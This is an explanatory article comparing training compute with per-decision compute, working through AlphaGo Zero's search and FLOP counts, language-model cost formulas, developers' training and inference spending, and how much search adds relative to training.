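# Computation in training and at decision time: learned models, test-time search and alignment

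## How much computation goes into training, and how much into one decision?

Programs that learn use computation at two times. First, developers train a model, which can take months on thousands of chips. The trained model then makes decisions, such as choosing a move in a game or answering a question, each of which takes seconds or minutes. People can choose how much computation to use for each decision. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, ran its networks many times before each move. Since 2024, leading language models have written long stretches of reasoning before answering.

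The balance matters for AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend. A model that looks harmless with little computation per task may be much more capable with a lot. A program that searches thousands of options for the one its own evaluation rates highest may choose one whose rating is wrong. Arguments about either point depend on the amounts of computation involved, which range over more than a dozen powers of ten.

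### Networks, training and search

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as the stones on a board or a piece of text, as numbers, then multiplies and adds them with its parameters, layer after layer, to produce output numbers. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, or network evaluation. To set the parameters during training, software runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, calculates what small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes those changes. Calculating the changes requires a backward pass through the network, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so learning from an example takes about three times as much computation as evaluating it. Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation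 used to make a decision after training has finished. All of this computation is measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol. Its network takes in a board position with the last few moves and outputs a policy and a value. The policy is a list of probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The value is a number that estimates the current player's chance of winning. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had a separate network for each.

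AlphaGo Zero searches for a move instead of always playing the most probable one under its policy. It runs simulations, each of which follows one line of play to a new position and has the network evaluate that position once. It then plays the move that comes out best. A search of 1,600 simulations therefore takes about 1,600 network evaluations.

Elo ratings measure the strength of Go and chess players, and only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. The expected score of player a against player b is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400)), where R is the rating. A player with a 200-point lead should win about three games in four, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one. (Silver and colleagues mistakenly print e instead of 10 in the formula, which would give only 62% for a 200-point lead, while they themselves state 75%.) They rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master, an earlier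 version that had started from human games, at 4,858. With a lead of 327 points, Zero should win 87% of the time. It won 89 games in a 100-game match, with much more thinking time than in the games used for the ratings. Ratings based only on a program's games against its own versions are unrealistically high, so Silver and colleagues tied the scale to results against human players.

### The count for AlphaGo Zero

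In a training run of about three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move. Both numbers come from the paper, which doesn't give the average length of a game. Assuming 200 moves, which is reasonable for Go, self-play took about 980 million moves and roughly 1.6 trillion network evaluations. A single move with the same settings takes 1,600 evaluations, so training used about a billion times as much computation as one decision.

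The ratio of a billion is the number of moves the program made during training. It did the same amount of search per move in training as in play, so the factor of 1,600 cancels.

If anything, 1.6 trillion is too high. AlphaGo Zero cut games short by resigning when it had clearly lost, except in a tenth of games, where DeepMind switched resignation off as a check. It also kept the part of its search tree below the move it had just played, which may have spared it some evaluations on the next move. Simulations that reached the end of a game took their result from the rules and needed no network. The test games raise the total slightly. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, which makes 280,000 games over 700,000 steps, or about 6% more. A different guess about game length would matter more than any of these, but even an average of 300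 moves would raise the total by only half.

The count so far leaves out the learning itself. DeepMind updated the parameters 700,000 times, using 2,048 positions each time, or 1.4 billion positions in total. Learning from each position takes as much work as three forward passes, so the updates took the equivalent of about 4.3 billion evaluations, less than 0.3% of what self-play used. Practically all of AlphaGo Zero's training compute went into the search that produced games to learn from. Any sensible figure for training compute has to include the computation that makes the training data. Leaving it out here would understate the total by a factor of more than 300.

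The paper also describes the network in enough detail to estimate its FLOP. Nearly all the arithmetic is in 38 layers, each of which applies 256 filters of size 3 × 3 to 256 input channels at all 361 points of the board. That comes to about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for one evaluation, 2.6 × 10¹³ for a move and 2.5 × 10²² for the whole run. At 0.4 seconds a search, one machine playing one game at a time would have taken twelve years. To finish in three days, DeepMind must have run about 1,500 searches at once, and that much hardware can run just as many copies of the finished player.

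Training AlphaGo Zero took about a billion times as much computation as choosing one move, and choosing a move by search takes 1,600 times as much as one network evaluation, which is all the network needs to name a move outright. These ratios are easy to confuse, and someone who has heard only that "AlphaGo uses a lot of computation to pick a move" could come away with just one of them. Both ratios change if the program thinks for longer. One of the paper's tournaments allowed five seconds a move, which is enough time for about 20,000 simulations at the speed of self-play. The search would then use about 20,000 times as much computation as one evaluation, and training would use only about 80 million times as much as one move.

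DeepMind also trained a second version, with a network twice as deep, for 40 days on 29 million games. On the same assumptions, that run took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020.

### The count for a language model

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with one forward pass for each. The arithmetic is simpler than for the Go network, which applies each filter at 361 points of the board. In an ordinary language model, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. In training, the backward pass triples that to 6N, so training on D tokens takes 6ND. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) use both formulas in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI.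 *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) gives the same 6N per training token for dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

Dividing the computation for training, 6ND, by the computation for generating one token, 2N, gives 3D. Training a model therefore takes as much computation as generating three times as many tokens as it was trained on, regardless of its size.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (N = 10¹¹) on ten trillion tokens (D = 10¹³) takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating one token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A short answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so training uses as much computation as 30 billion such answers. If the model reasons for a million tokens before it answers, the decision takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and training uses as much computation as 30 million such decisions.

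| FLOP | One evaluation | One decision | Training | Training ÷ decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 1,600 simulations a move | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10²² | 1 billion |
| Language model, 1,000-token answer | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 30 billion |
| Language model, million-token reasoning | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 30 million |

Even writing the short answer takes a thousand network evaluations, about as many as an AlphaGo Zero move, but they are not a search, because the model writes one text from start to finish without comparing it with alternatives. It is harder to say whether a million tokens of reasoning amount to a search, since a model can try several approaches within one text and drop the ones that fail.

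The formulas are approximate. They leave out the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the earlier ones and whose total computation grows with the square of the text's length. Processing a million tokens as a single text would therefore take noticeably more than 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Reading the user's question takes about as much computation per token as writing the answer. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for any given token, so N should count only those. 6ND covers learning from text that already exists. If a developer then trains the model on its own attempts at problems, generating those attempts takes extra computation, which counts as training just as AlphaGo Zero's self-play does.

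For models whose details are unknown, Villalobos and Atkinson suggest estimating the compute for one inference, by which they mean one forward pass, as roughly the square root of the training compute. They put GPT-3's training at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and a forward pass at 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The square root of the training figure is 5.5 × 10¹¹, which is within a factor of two of their forward-pass figure.

The rule works because developers have tended to increase N and D together. The 2022 Chinchilla scaling law implies that a fixed amount of training computation gives the best results with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. If D = 20N, the training computation 6ND equals 120N². The square root of that is about 11N, while a forward pass takes 2N. The rule therefore overstates the computation in a forward pass by a factor of about 5.5, which is tolerable for a shortcut that spans twelve powers of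 ten.

The square-root rule becomes less accurate as developers train on more text per parameter. For the example model, which has 100 tokens per parameter, the square root is 12 times the actual figure. Any agreement is also a coincidence of units, because counting operations in pairs instead of singly would change the result. The rule estimates the computation for a single token, so a thousand-token answer takes a thousand times as much.

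### All the decisions together

A commercial model is trained to make many decisions. The total computation it uses for them before its developer retires it can be more or less than the computation used in training, and this comparison matters more to the people paying for the chips than the one between training and a single decision.

Villalobos and Atkinson imagine 300 million users who each ask one question a day and get 1,000 tokens back, which takes 110 trillion forward passes a year. Training a model of GPT-3's size on the Chinchilla recipe takes 3.5 trillion tokens, equivalent to about 10 trillion forward passes, so a year of answers takes ten times as much computation as the training. For the example model with ten trillion training tokens, the same users would match the training computation in 100 days. With million-token reasoning runs, they would match it after 30 million runs,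 one for every ten users. Chien and coauthors, cited in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025), assumed as many requests as a search engine receives and estimated that answering them would take 1,386 times what training GPT-3 took. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, would have to play millions of games before its moves took as much computation as its training, and its published matches ran to a hundred games each.

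Even with assumptions this free, Ege Erdil argued in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* that there is a regularity in how computation is split between the two. He started from a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of the time were trained on something like ten trillion tokens, and training on a token took three times as much computation as generating one. Training a model therefore took nearly as much computation as a year of inference, and Erdil thought this was not a coincidence.

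His argument relies on a tradeoff between training and inference. Within limits, a developer can reach the same quality of answer with more compute for one and less for the other. One way is to train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla recipe suggests, which reduces the compute needed for every later answer. Suppose that ten times the training compute allows a tenth of the inference compute, and that a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) to train a model and 100 to run it. Raising training to 10 zettaFLOP lowers inference to 10, so the total falls from 101 to 20 with no difference that users notice. As long as one amount is much larger than the other, reducing the larger by increasing the smaller lowers the total, and the saving stops when they are equal.

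The exchange rate between training and inference compute need not be one to one. Let β powers of ten of training compute trade for α powers of ten of inference compute, and let T and I be the amounts used for each. Shifting compute from training to inference by a small step t changes the total to T × 10^(−βt) + I × 10^(αt). The total is smallest when its slope at t = 0 is zero, which gives βT = αI, so training's share is α/(α + β). If ten times the training compute cuts inference compute a hundredfold, training should get two thirds of the total. Erdil checks this with a budget of 300 zettaFLOP. Starting from an even split of 150 and 150, a small shift towards training lowers the total to about 283 at the same performance. Starting from 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same shift raises it to about 315.

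A small error in the exchange rate would not change the result much. For training to use ten times as much computation as inference, or the reverse, the rate would have to differ from one to one by a factor of ten, and the measured rates don't come close. For the smaller-model method, Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that increasing training computation by 1.2 powers of ten reduces inference computation by 0.7 powers of ten. If we treat this as the average rate over the whole range, training would account for 37% of the total and inference 63%. The argument also requires the exchange rate to hold only near the developer's current balance of training and inference, not over a wide range.

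The argument holds only if developers can still trade more training for less inference, and Erdil sees this as its main weakness. A developer who has already shrunk the model as far as possible, and still faces an inference bill ten times the training bill, can no longer make that trade. Developers also don't know in advance how popular a model will be, although Erdil assumes they do, and an unexpected success will shift the balance towards inference until the next model arrives. Computation also gets cheaper over time, which favours spending on inference because it happens later. Long reasoning runs, however, need not shift the balance permanently. If they raise the inference bill, it becomes worth training the model further so that it reaches the same answers in fewer tokens.

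### What developers actually spend

Most industry figures attribute more than half of AI energy use or computing to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites Google's report that inference took 60% of its machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, and Meta's figure of 65% for 2022. Google based its figure on one sampled week in each of the three years. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* gives a historical range of 35% to 60%, from before chatbots were widely used, and Schneider Electric's projection of 85% by 2028. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* repeats an estimate of 80% to 90% for all AI computing today, which is second-hand and hard to check. Industry totals also include the many companies that run models but never train one, so even if the 85% figure is correct, we can't infer from it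 how a developer divides its own chips between training and inference.

The developers' accounts suggest the opposite. Drawing on press reports, Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for inference, plus $1 billion for research compute spread over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 split at roughly half for research and training and half for inference. Leaked accounts are roughly consistent with that. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* reports $19.18 billion in research and development expenses for 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, and $7.5 billion in cost of revenue. If the Microsoft payments were all for computing and the cost of revenue was all inference, neither of which is certain, inference took 41% of the combined total. For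 Anthropic, Epoch AI estimated about $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference in 2025, or 40% for inference.

The best figures so far come from Anthropic's IPO prospectus, which the company filed publicly on 26 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that at most 27% of this went into serving paying customers, compared with at most 44% a year earlier. Free access to Claude could add up to $640 million, which would bring inference for outside users to about a third of the spending.

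That figure still understates inference, because Anthropic's staff use Claude heavily and the company counts their use as research and development. Anthropic also reports that customers wanted more computation than it had, so a shortage of chips reduced the share that went to serving them. A developer short of chips isn't free to choose the cheapest split between training and inference, as Erdil's argument assumes it is.

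By these figures, the two companies spent between one and three dollars on research and training for each dollar on inference, which fits Erdil's prediction that neither side would outweigh the other tenfold. But his argument concerns the training of the model that users end up with, and research spending covers much more. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. For the speech model Moshi, the one case with a full public breakdown, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that training the final models took less than 4% of all the compute, while 71% went into designing the architecture and tuning the training settings. Moshi was a research project with a new design, and a company scaling up a familiar design presumably uses a smaller share of its compute for such work.

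Experiments make later answers cheaper because they lead to better models of the same size, but nobody has measured by how much, so the parity argument can't account for them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. If more than half of that went into experiments, the final training runs cost less than $2.5 billion, compared with $1.8 billion for inference. The final runs may already have cost less than inference.

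## How does AlphaGo use its network many times to choose one move?

AlphaGo Zero's network has a fixed number of layers of fixed size, so each run takes the same amount of computation, however hard the position is. Running it again on the same position gives the same output, so to use more computation on a hard decision, the program has to run the network on positions that could arise a few moves later.

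AlphaGo played better with a fast network that it could run many times than with a slightly more accurate but much slower one. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) compared the two in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper on the original AlphaGo. They ran a policy network on all eight rotations and reflections of each position and averaged the outputs. Its accuracy at predicting expert moves rose from 55.9% to 57.0%, but each evaluation took 55.3 milliseconds instead of 7.1. When the network picked moves on its own, its win rate against AlphaGo's standard policy network rose from 67% to 69%. When it was used inside the search, the win rate fell from 55% to 5%, presumably because the search could do only about an eighth as many evaluations in the same time.

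### Why the program can't check everything

A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are 250¹⁵⁰, or roughly 10³⁶⁰, possible games. Chess, with 35 moves a turn and games of 80 moves, has about 10¹²³. Many Go games pass through the same positions, but the lecture notes *AlphaGo* put the number of legal positions at about 10¹⁷⁰. Looking only four moves ahead, two for each player, means considering 3.9 billion positions. AlphaGo Zero would need 11 days to evaluate them all at the speed of its self-play.

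From the 1950s, game programs relied on minimax search. The program looks as far ahead as it can, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards on the assumption that each player picks the move that is best for them. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) explains that programmers insisted on trying every move because one that looks harmless may hide an attack that only shows up several moves later. Alpha-beta pruning refines minimax by skipping branches that provably can't change the result. Minimax with this refinement was enough for superhuman chess, but it never worked well in Go.

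Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, deliberately leaves some moves unexamined. It grows a tree of possible continuations and mostly explores the branches that look best so far, so it may miss a good move. The name comes from the early versions, which judged a position by playing semi-random games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero's search is still called Monte Carlo tree search, although it plays no such games.

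### One simulation, step by step

The root of the tree is the current position. Each branch is a legal move leading to the next position. For every move a from a position s, the program stores three numbers. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the policy gives the move. N(s,a) is the visit count, the number of simulations that have gone through the move. Q(s,a) is the average value those simulations returned, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

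A simulation starts with selection. From the root, the program walks down the tree, and at each position it takes the move with the largest

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

where Σ N(s,b) adds up the visits to all the moves b from that position. It stops when it reaches a position that the tree doesn't contain yet. The same rule picks the moves of both players, with values counted from the side of the player to move, so the opponent's moves in the tree are the ones that look good for the opponent.

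The first term, Q(s,a), favours moves that have done well. The second term is a bonus for moves that may be worth trying again. The prior makes this bonus larger for moves the policy favours, and the divisor, 1 + N(s,a), shrinks it each time the search tries the move. The square root makes a move's bonus grow slowly while the simulations try other moves. The constant c sets how heavily the bonus weighs against Q(s,a).

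Over a long search, the average comes to matter more than the bonus. If a move keeps receiving half of all visits, its bonus after n visits is roughly proportional to √n/n, or 1/√n, which shrinks towards zero. A move the search has never tried has a bonus of c × P × √n, which grows without limit, so the search must eventually try it. The *AlphaGo* lecture notes give the rule without the square root, which makes it easier to read but removes this guarantee. An untried move's score would then stay the same, and the search could ignore it forever once another move had a higher average.

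In the next steps, expansion and evaluation, the program adds the new position to the tree, with a branch for every legal move, and sets N and Q to zero for each branch. It then runs the network once on that position. The policy output supplies the priors for the new branches, and the value output becomes the result of the simulation. AlphaGo Zero randomly rotates or reflects the board before each run. Go's rules are the same in all eight orientations, so mistakes the network makes in only one orientation partly average out over the search.

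In the last step, backup, the program goes back along the path to the root, adds one visit to each move on it, and includes the new value in each move's average. For example, if a move has two visits and an average of 0.3, a new value of 0 brings it to three visits and an average of 0.2. The next simulation starts from the root with the updated numbers. Each simulation needs only one network evaluation, however deep it goes, because the program reads the numbers for positions already in the tree from memory.

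### Ten simulations by hand

In this example, a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. On its own, the network would play A. The program has already evaluated the root, which produced the priors, and c is 1. The values in the table are invented and are from the point of view of the player choosing the move.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value returned | Visits to A, B, C |
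|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.2 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | 0.4 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.17 | B | 0.2 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.20 | B | 0.3 | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.22 | B | 0.2 | 2, 4, 0 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.24 | A | −0.1 | 3, 4, 0 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.26 | B | 0.4 | 3, 5, 0 |
| 9 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.28 | B | 0.3 | 3, 6, 0 |
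| 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.30 | B | 0.3 | 3, 7, 0 |

At first there are no visits, so the square root is zero and all three scores are equal. In this example, the tie goes to the move with the highest prior, A, and the simulation returns 0.1. In the second simulation, A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.40 and is chosen again. The simulation goes one move deeper, to the opponent's reply, and returns −0.2, which lowers A's average to −0.05.

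In the third simulation, A scores −0.05 + 0.6 × √2/3 = 0.23, while B, still untried, scores 0.3 × √2 = 0.42. The search tries B, gets a value of 0.4, and spends most of the remaining simulations on it. By the fifth simulation, B has more visits than A. By the seventh, A's bonus has grown enough for the search to try A once more, with another poor result. After ten simulations, B leads by seven visits to three, so the search chooses B instead of A, the network's first choice.

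The search hasn't visited C yet. If B kept returning 0.3 and A kept returning −0.1, the search would first try C in its 18th simulation.

The choice of c matters a lot in a search this short. Silver and colleagues set it to 5 for the match against Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo beat in October 2015. With c at 5 and similar values, A would still lead after ten simulations, with five visits to B's four and C's one. B would take the lead only after several dozen simulations. A large c makes the search follow the policy for longer before it relies on its own averages, which suits a program that runs thousands of simulations.

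Minimax would judge A by the opponent's best reply alone, whereas Monte Carlo tree search averages the results of every simulation through A. A's first value of 0.1, which was too high, therefore stays in the average even after the search has found a strong reply. The error shrinks with more simulations because the selection rule sends a growing share of them through the strongest replies, and the averages converge to the minimax values.

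### What the policy and the value save

The policy narrows the tree. In a real position with 250 legal moves, most priors are far below C's 0.1. If the best move's score settles at about 0.3 and c is 1, the search won't try a new move with a prior of 0.001 until 0.001 × √n exceeds 0.3, which takes 90,000 simulations. A search of 1,600 simulations would never try that move.

If the program treated all 250 moves alike, 1,600 evaluations wouldn't even cover the 62,500 positions two moves ahead. With three serious candidates a turn, they would cover every line of play six moves deep, with about 500 left over. A real search spreads its evaluations less evenly and follows a few lines much further.

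Using the policy to narrow the search saves computation, but the search may then never try a strong move to which the policy gives almost no probability. During self-play, DeepMind mixed random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%, so that any move had some chance of being tried.

The strongest policy isn't necessarily the best guide for a search. The 2016 AlphaGo had one policy network trained to predict human moves and another that had improved on it through self-play. The second won more than 80% of their games when each played without search, but AlphaGo played better when its search used the human-trained network. A search needs alternatives to compare, and Silver and colleagues suggest that people play a varied range of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates on the single best one.

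The value network's estimate of who will win shortens the search tree, because the program does not have to follow each line of play to the end of the game. The 2016 team compared this estimate with the average result of 100 games played out from the same position. One run of the network was nearly as accurate as games in which the strong self-play policy chose every move, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

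Together the two outputs let a program play well with few evaluations. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, adapted AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. In chess, AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading chess program with an alpha-beta search and a hand-designed evaluation, searched 70 million. AlphaZero won their 100-game match without losing a game. The ratio of almost 900 to one measures how selective AlphaZero's search was, not how much computation it saved, because each of its evaluations took far more computation than one of Stockfish's.

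### Why the most visited move wins

When the time is up, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average value, because an average can be based on very few evaluations.

Suppose the search continues and first tries C in the 18th simulation, where the network mistakenly returns 0.8. C now has by far the highest average, but it comes from a single evaluation, while B's average of 0.3 comes from twelve. If the search stopped here, a program that picked the move with the highest average value would play C, while one that picked the most visited move would play B.

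If the search continues, C's high average draws the next simulations to C. Two more values of −0.2 would lower that average to 0.13 and send the search back to B. If the 0.8 was right, C keeps attracting simulations and eventually overtakes B in visits. A move collects many visits only if its average holds up as the search looks deeper into it, whereas a high average can come from a single simulation. The 2016 AlphaGo also searched longer when the most visited move didn't have the highest average.

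Visit counts do not correct for a mistake that the network repeats throughout a branch. If the network overrates every position that follows C, C's average stays high and the search keeps visiting it.

For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, which in the example would mean B 70% of the time and A 30%. This gives the network a greater variety of positions to learn from. After those 30 moves, and throughout its matches, it plays the most visited move.

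The next search reuses the counts and averages that still apply after the opponent's reply. The 2016 version also kept searching during the opponent's turn.

### From 1,202 processors to four chips

The search in the 2016 AlphaGo was more complicated, because it evaluated each new position in two ways. The value network gave an estimate, and the program also played a rollout, which is one quick game from that position to the end. It then averaged the two results. If the network gave 0.2 and the rollout ended in a loss, which counts as −1, the position received −0.4.

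Rollouts had to be fast, so a much simpler policy chose the moves. It matched expert moves only 24% of the time, compared with 57% for the policy network, but it took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds. A 200-move rollout therefore took 0.4 milliseconds instead of 0.6 seconds. Rollouts gave exact results of weak play, while the value network approximated the results of strong play. The version of AlphaGo that averaged the two evaluations won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one.

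This version did not run a network evaluation for every simulation. The program added a position to the tree only after about 40 simulations had reached it, and it adjusted this threshold so that the policy network could keep up. Before the position was added, each simulation that reached it ran a new rollout, but the value network evaluated the position only once.

Ordinary processors (CPUs) handled the tree and the rollouts, while graphics processors (GPUs) ran the networks. Forty simulations ran at the same time. To keep them from all choosing the same path, AlphaGo recorded three imaginary losses on each move of a path as soon as a simulation took it. It removed these losses when the real result came in.

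AlphaGo Zero dropped the rollouts and used one network with two outputs. Every simulation that reaches a new position expands it immediately and waits for the network to evaluate it. Silver and colleagues found that merging the two networks made the program slightly worse at predicting moves but better at judging positions, and raised its rating by about 600 Elo points. Part of the gain came from running only one network per position, but they attributed more of it to the shared layers, which had to learn features useful for both tasks.

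| Version | Networks | Rollouts | Hardware during play | Thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, single machine | Separate policy and value | Yes | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 5 seconds a move in tournaments |
| AlphaGo, distributed, which beat Fan Hui | Separate policy and value | Yes | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 5 seconds a move in tournaments; 1 hour a game against Fan Hui, plus three periods of 30 seconds |
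| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Separate and larger | Yes | 48 TPUs | 2 hours a game, plus three periods of 60 seconds |
| AlphaGo Zero | One with two outputs | No | 4 TPUs | 0.4 seconds a move in self-play; 5 seconds in tournaments; 2 hours a game in matches, plus three periods of 60 seconds |

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match. It used a twelfth as many TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

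The time limits don't determine the exact number of simulations. In Go, AlphaZero searched about 16,000 positions a second on a machine with four TPUs, so it could search 80,000 in five seconds, four times as many as AlphaGo Zero would at its self-play speed. In its matches, AlphaZero had one minute a move, which would allow almost a million.

### Searching without the rules

During the search, all these programs use ordinary code to apply the rules of the game, working out which moves are legal, what the board looks like after each one, and whether the game is over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces that code with a learned model. One function turns the current board or screen into a set of numbers called a hidden state. A second, the dynamics function, takes a hidden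 state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state, along with any points scored. A third, the prediction function, takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a value, just as AlphaGo Zero's network does for a board. Each simulation selects moves down to an untried one, runs the dynamics function to get the new state, runs the prediction function to evaluate it, and backs up the result. The program stores the new state and its evaluation, so later simulations can pass through that state without computing it again.

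Training only requires the hidden state to lead to accurate predictions of the policy, the value and the points. The state doesn't have to look like a board or contain enough information to reconstruct one. MuZero checks the rules for legal moves at the root, but deeper in the tree it relies only on the network having learned to give illegal moves hardly any probability. The search can continue past the end of a game, where the network should keep predicting the same result.

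The learned model adds little computation. Each MuZero simulation runs a small prediction function and a dynamics function with 16 blocks of layers, while AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero 800 simulations a move in board games, which took about 0.1 seconds, and 50 in Atari video games, which have at most 18 possible actions. They trained the model to predict five steps ahead, although searches can go deeper. In Go, searching with the learned model still matched searching with the true rules, even with up to ten seconds a move. Longer searches helped much less in the Atari games, where scores levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

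## How much does search add, and how much training would replace it?

Silver and colleagues also entered AlphaGo Zero's raw network in their tournament, which allowed five seconds a move. The raw network plays the most probable move under its policy, without search. It reached a rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the same network with search.

By the Elo formula, a lead of 2,130 points means odds of 10^(2130/400), or about 211,000 to one. The table applies the formula to the other versions in the tournament. AlphaGo Fan is the distributed version that beat Fan Hui.

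| Program, with search | Rating | Lead over the raw network | Games the raw network should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 2,130 | 1 in 211,000 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 1,803 | 1 in 32,000 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 684 | 1 in 52 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 89 | 3 in 8 |

The raw network, run once per move, was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 GPUs. It had learned from games in which a search picked every move, so the 2,130-point gap between playing with and without search measures only what search adds at decision time.

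The odds against the full program are calculated from Elo ratings, because testing them would take hundreds of thousands of games. Elo ratings assume that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by a correspondingly larger margin. That assumption fails for programs whose styles counter each other, as in rock-paper-scissors. I would read the top row as "hardly ever wins" and ignore the exact number.

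The ratings belong to the larger network that DeepMind trained for 40 days. In five seconds, the full program could run 10,000 to 20,000 simulations, depending on how much the extra layers slowed the search, so its computation per move was 13 or 14 doublings above the raw network's. On average, each doubling added about 150 rating points, enough to win 70% of games against the same program with half the search. The early doublings may have added more than the late ones.

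Search added much less to an earlier Go network. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a 12-layer network on human games until it predicted 55% of expert moves. With a tree search of 100,000 rollouts a move, the program beat the network alone in 87% of games, a lead of about 330 Elo points. With 10,000 rollouts it won 68%, a lead of about 130. This search had no value network, and its rollouts followed very simple patterns. The network was also slow relative to the search. It took 0.15 seconds to process a batch of 128 positions, while the program ran about 47,000 rollouts a second, so a search of 10,000 rollouts was mostly over before the first batch came back.

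The same experiments show that training can take the place of some search. Without any search, the network won 47% of its games against Pachi, a leading Go program of the time, when Pachi ran 10,000 rollouts a move, visiting about two million positions. One evaluation of the trained network was therefore about as effective as searching two million positions with cruder knowledge. When Pachi searched ten times as much, running 100,000 rollouts a move, the network won only 11%.

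### An exchange rate from Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) directly measured how training and search trade off. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Enlarging the board makes the game harder without changing its rules, which are simple enough to run very fast on a graphics card.

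Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each, and he saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He rated the snapshots by having them play each other, with 1,024 games for each pair. In both training and these games, every player searched a tree of 64 nodes, which takes 64 network evaluations. On his scale, perfect play has a rating of zero. His best models matched MoHex, an existing program that can play perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9.

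On every board size, strength rose smoothly with training compute, by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase, until it approached perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Before strength leveled off, a player with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two thirds of their games.

A toy model gives nearly the same result. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If the first player draws *a* numbers and the second draws *b*, each of the *a* + *b* draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). A player with twice the opponent's compute therefore wins with probability exactly two thirds.

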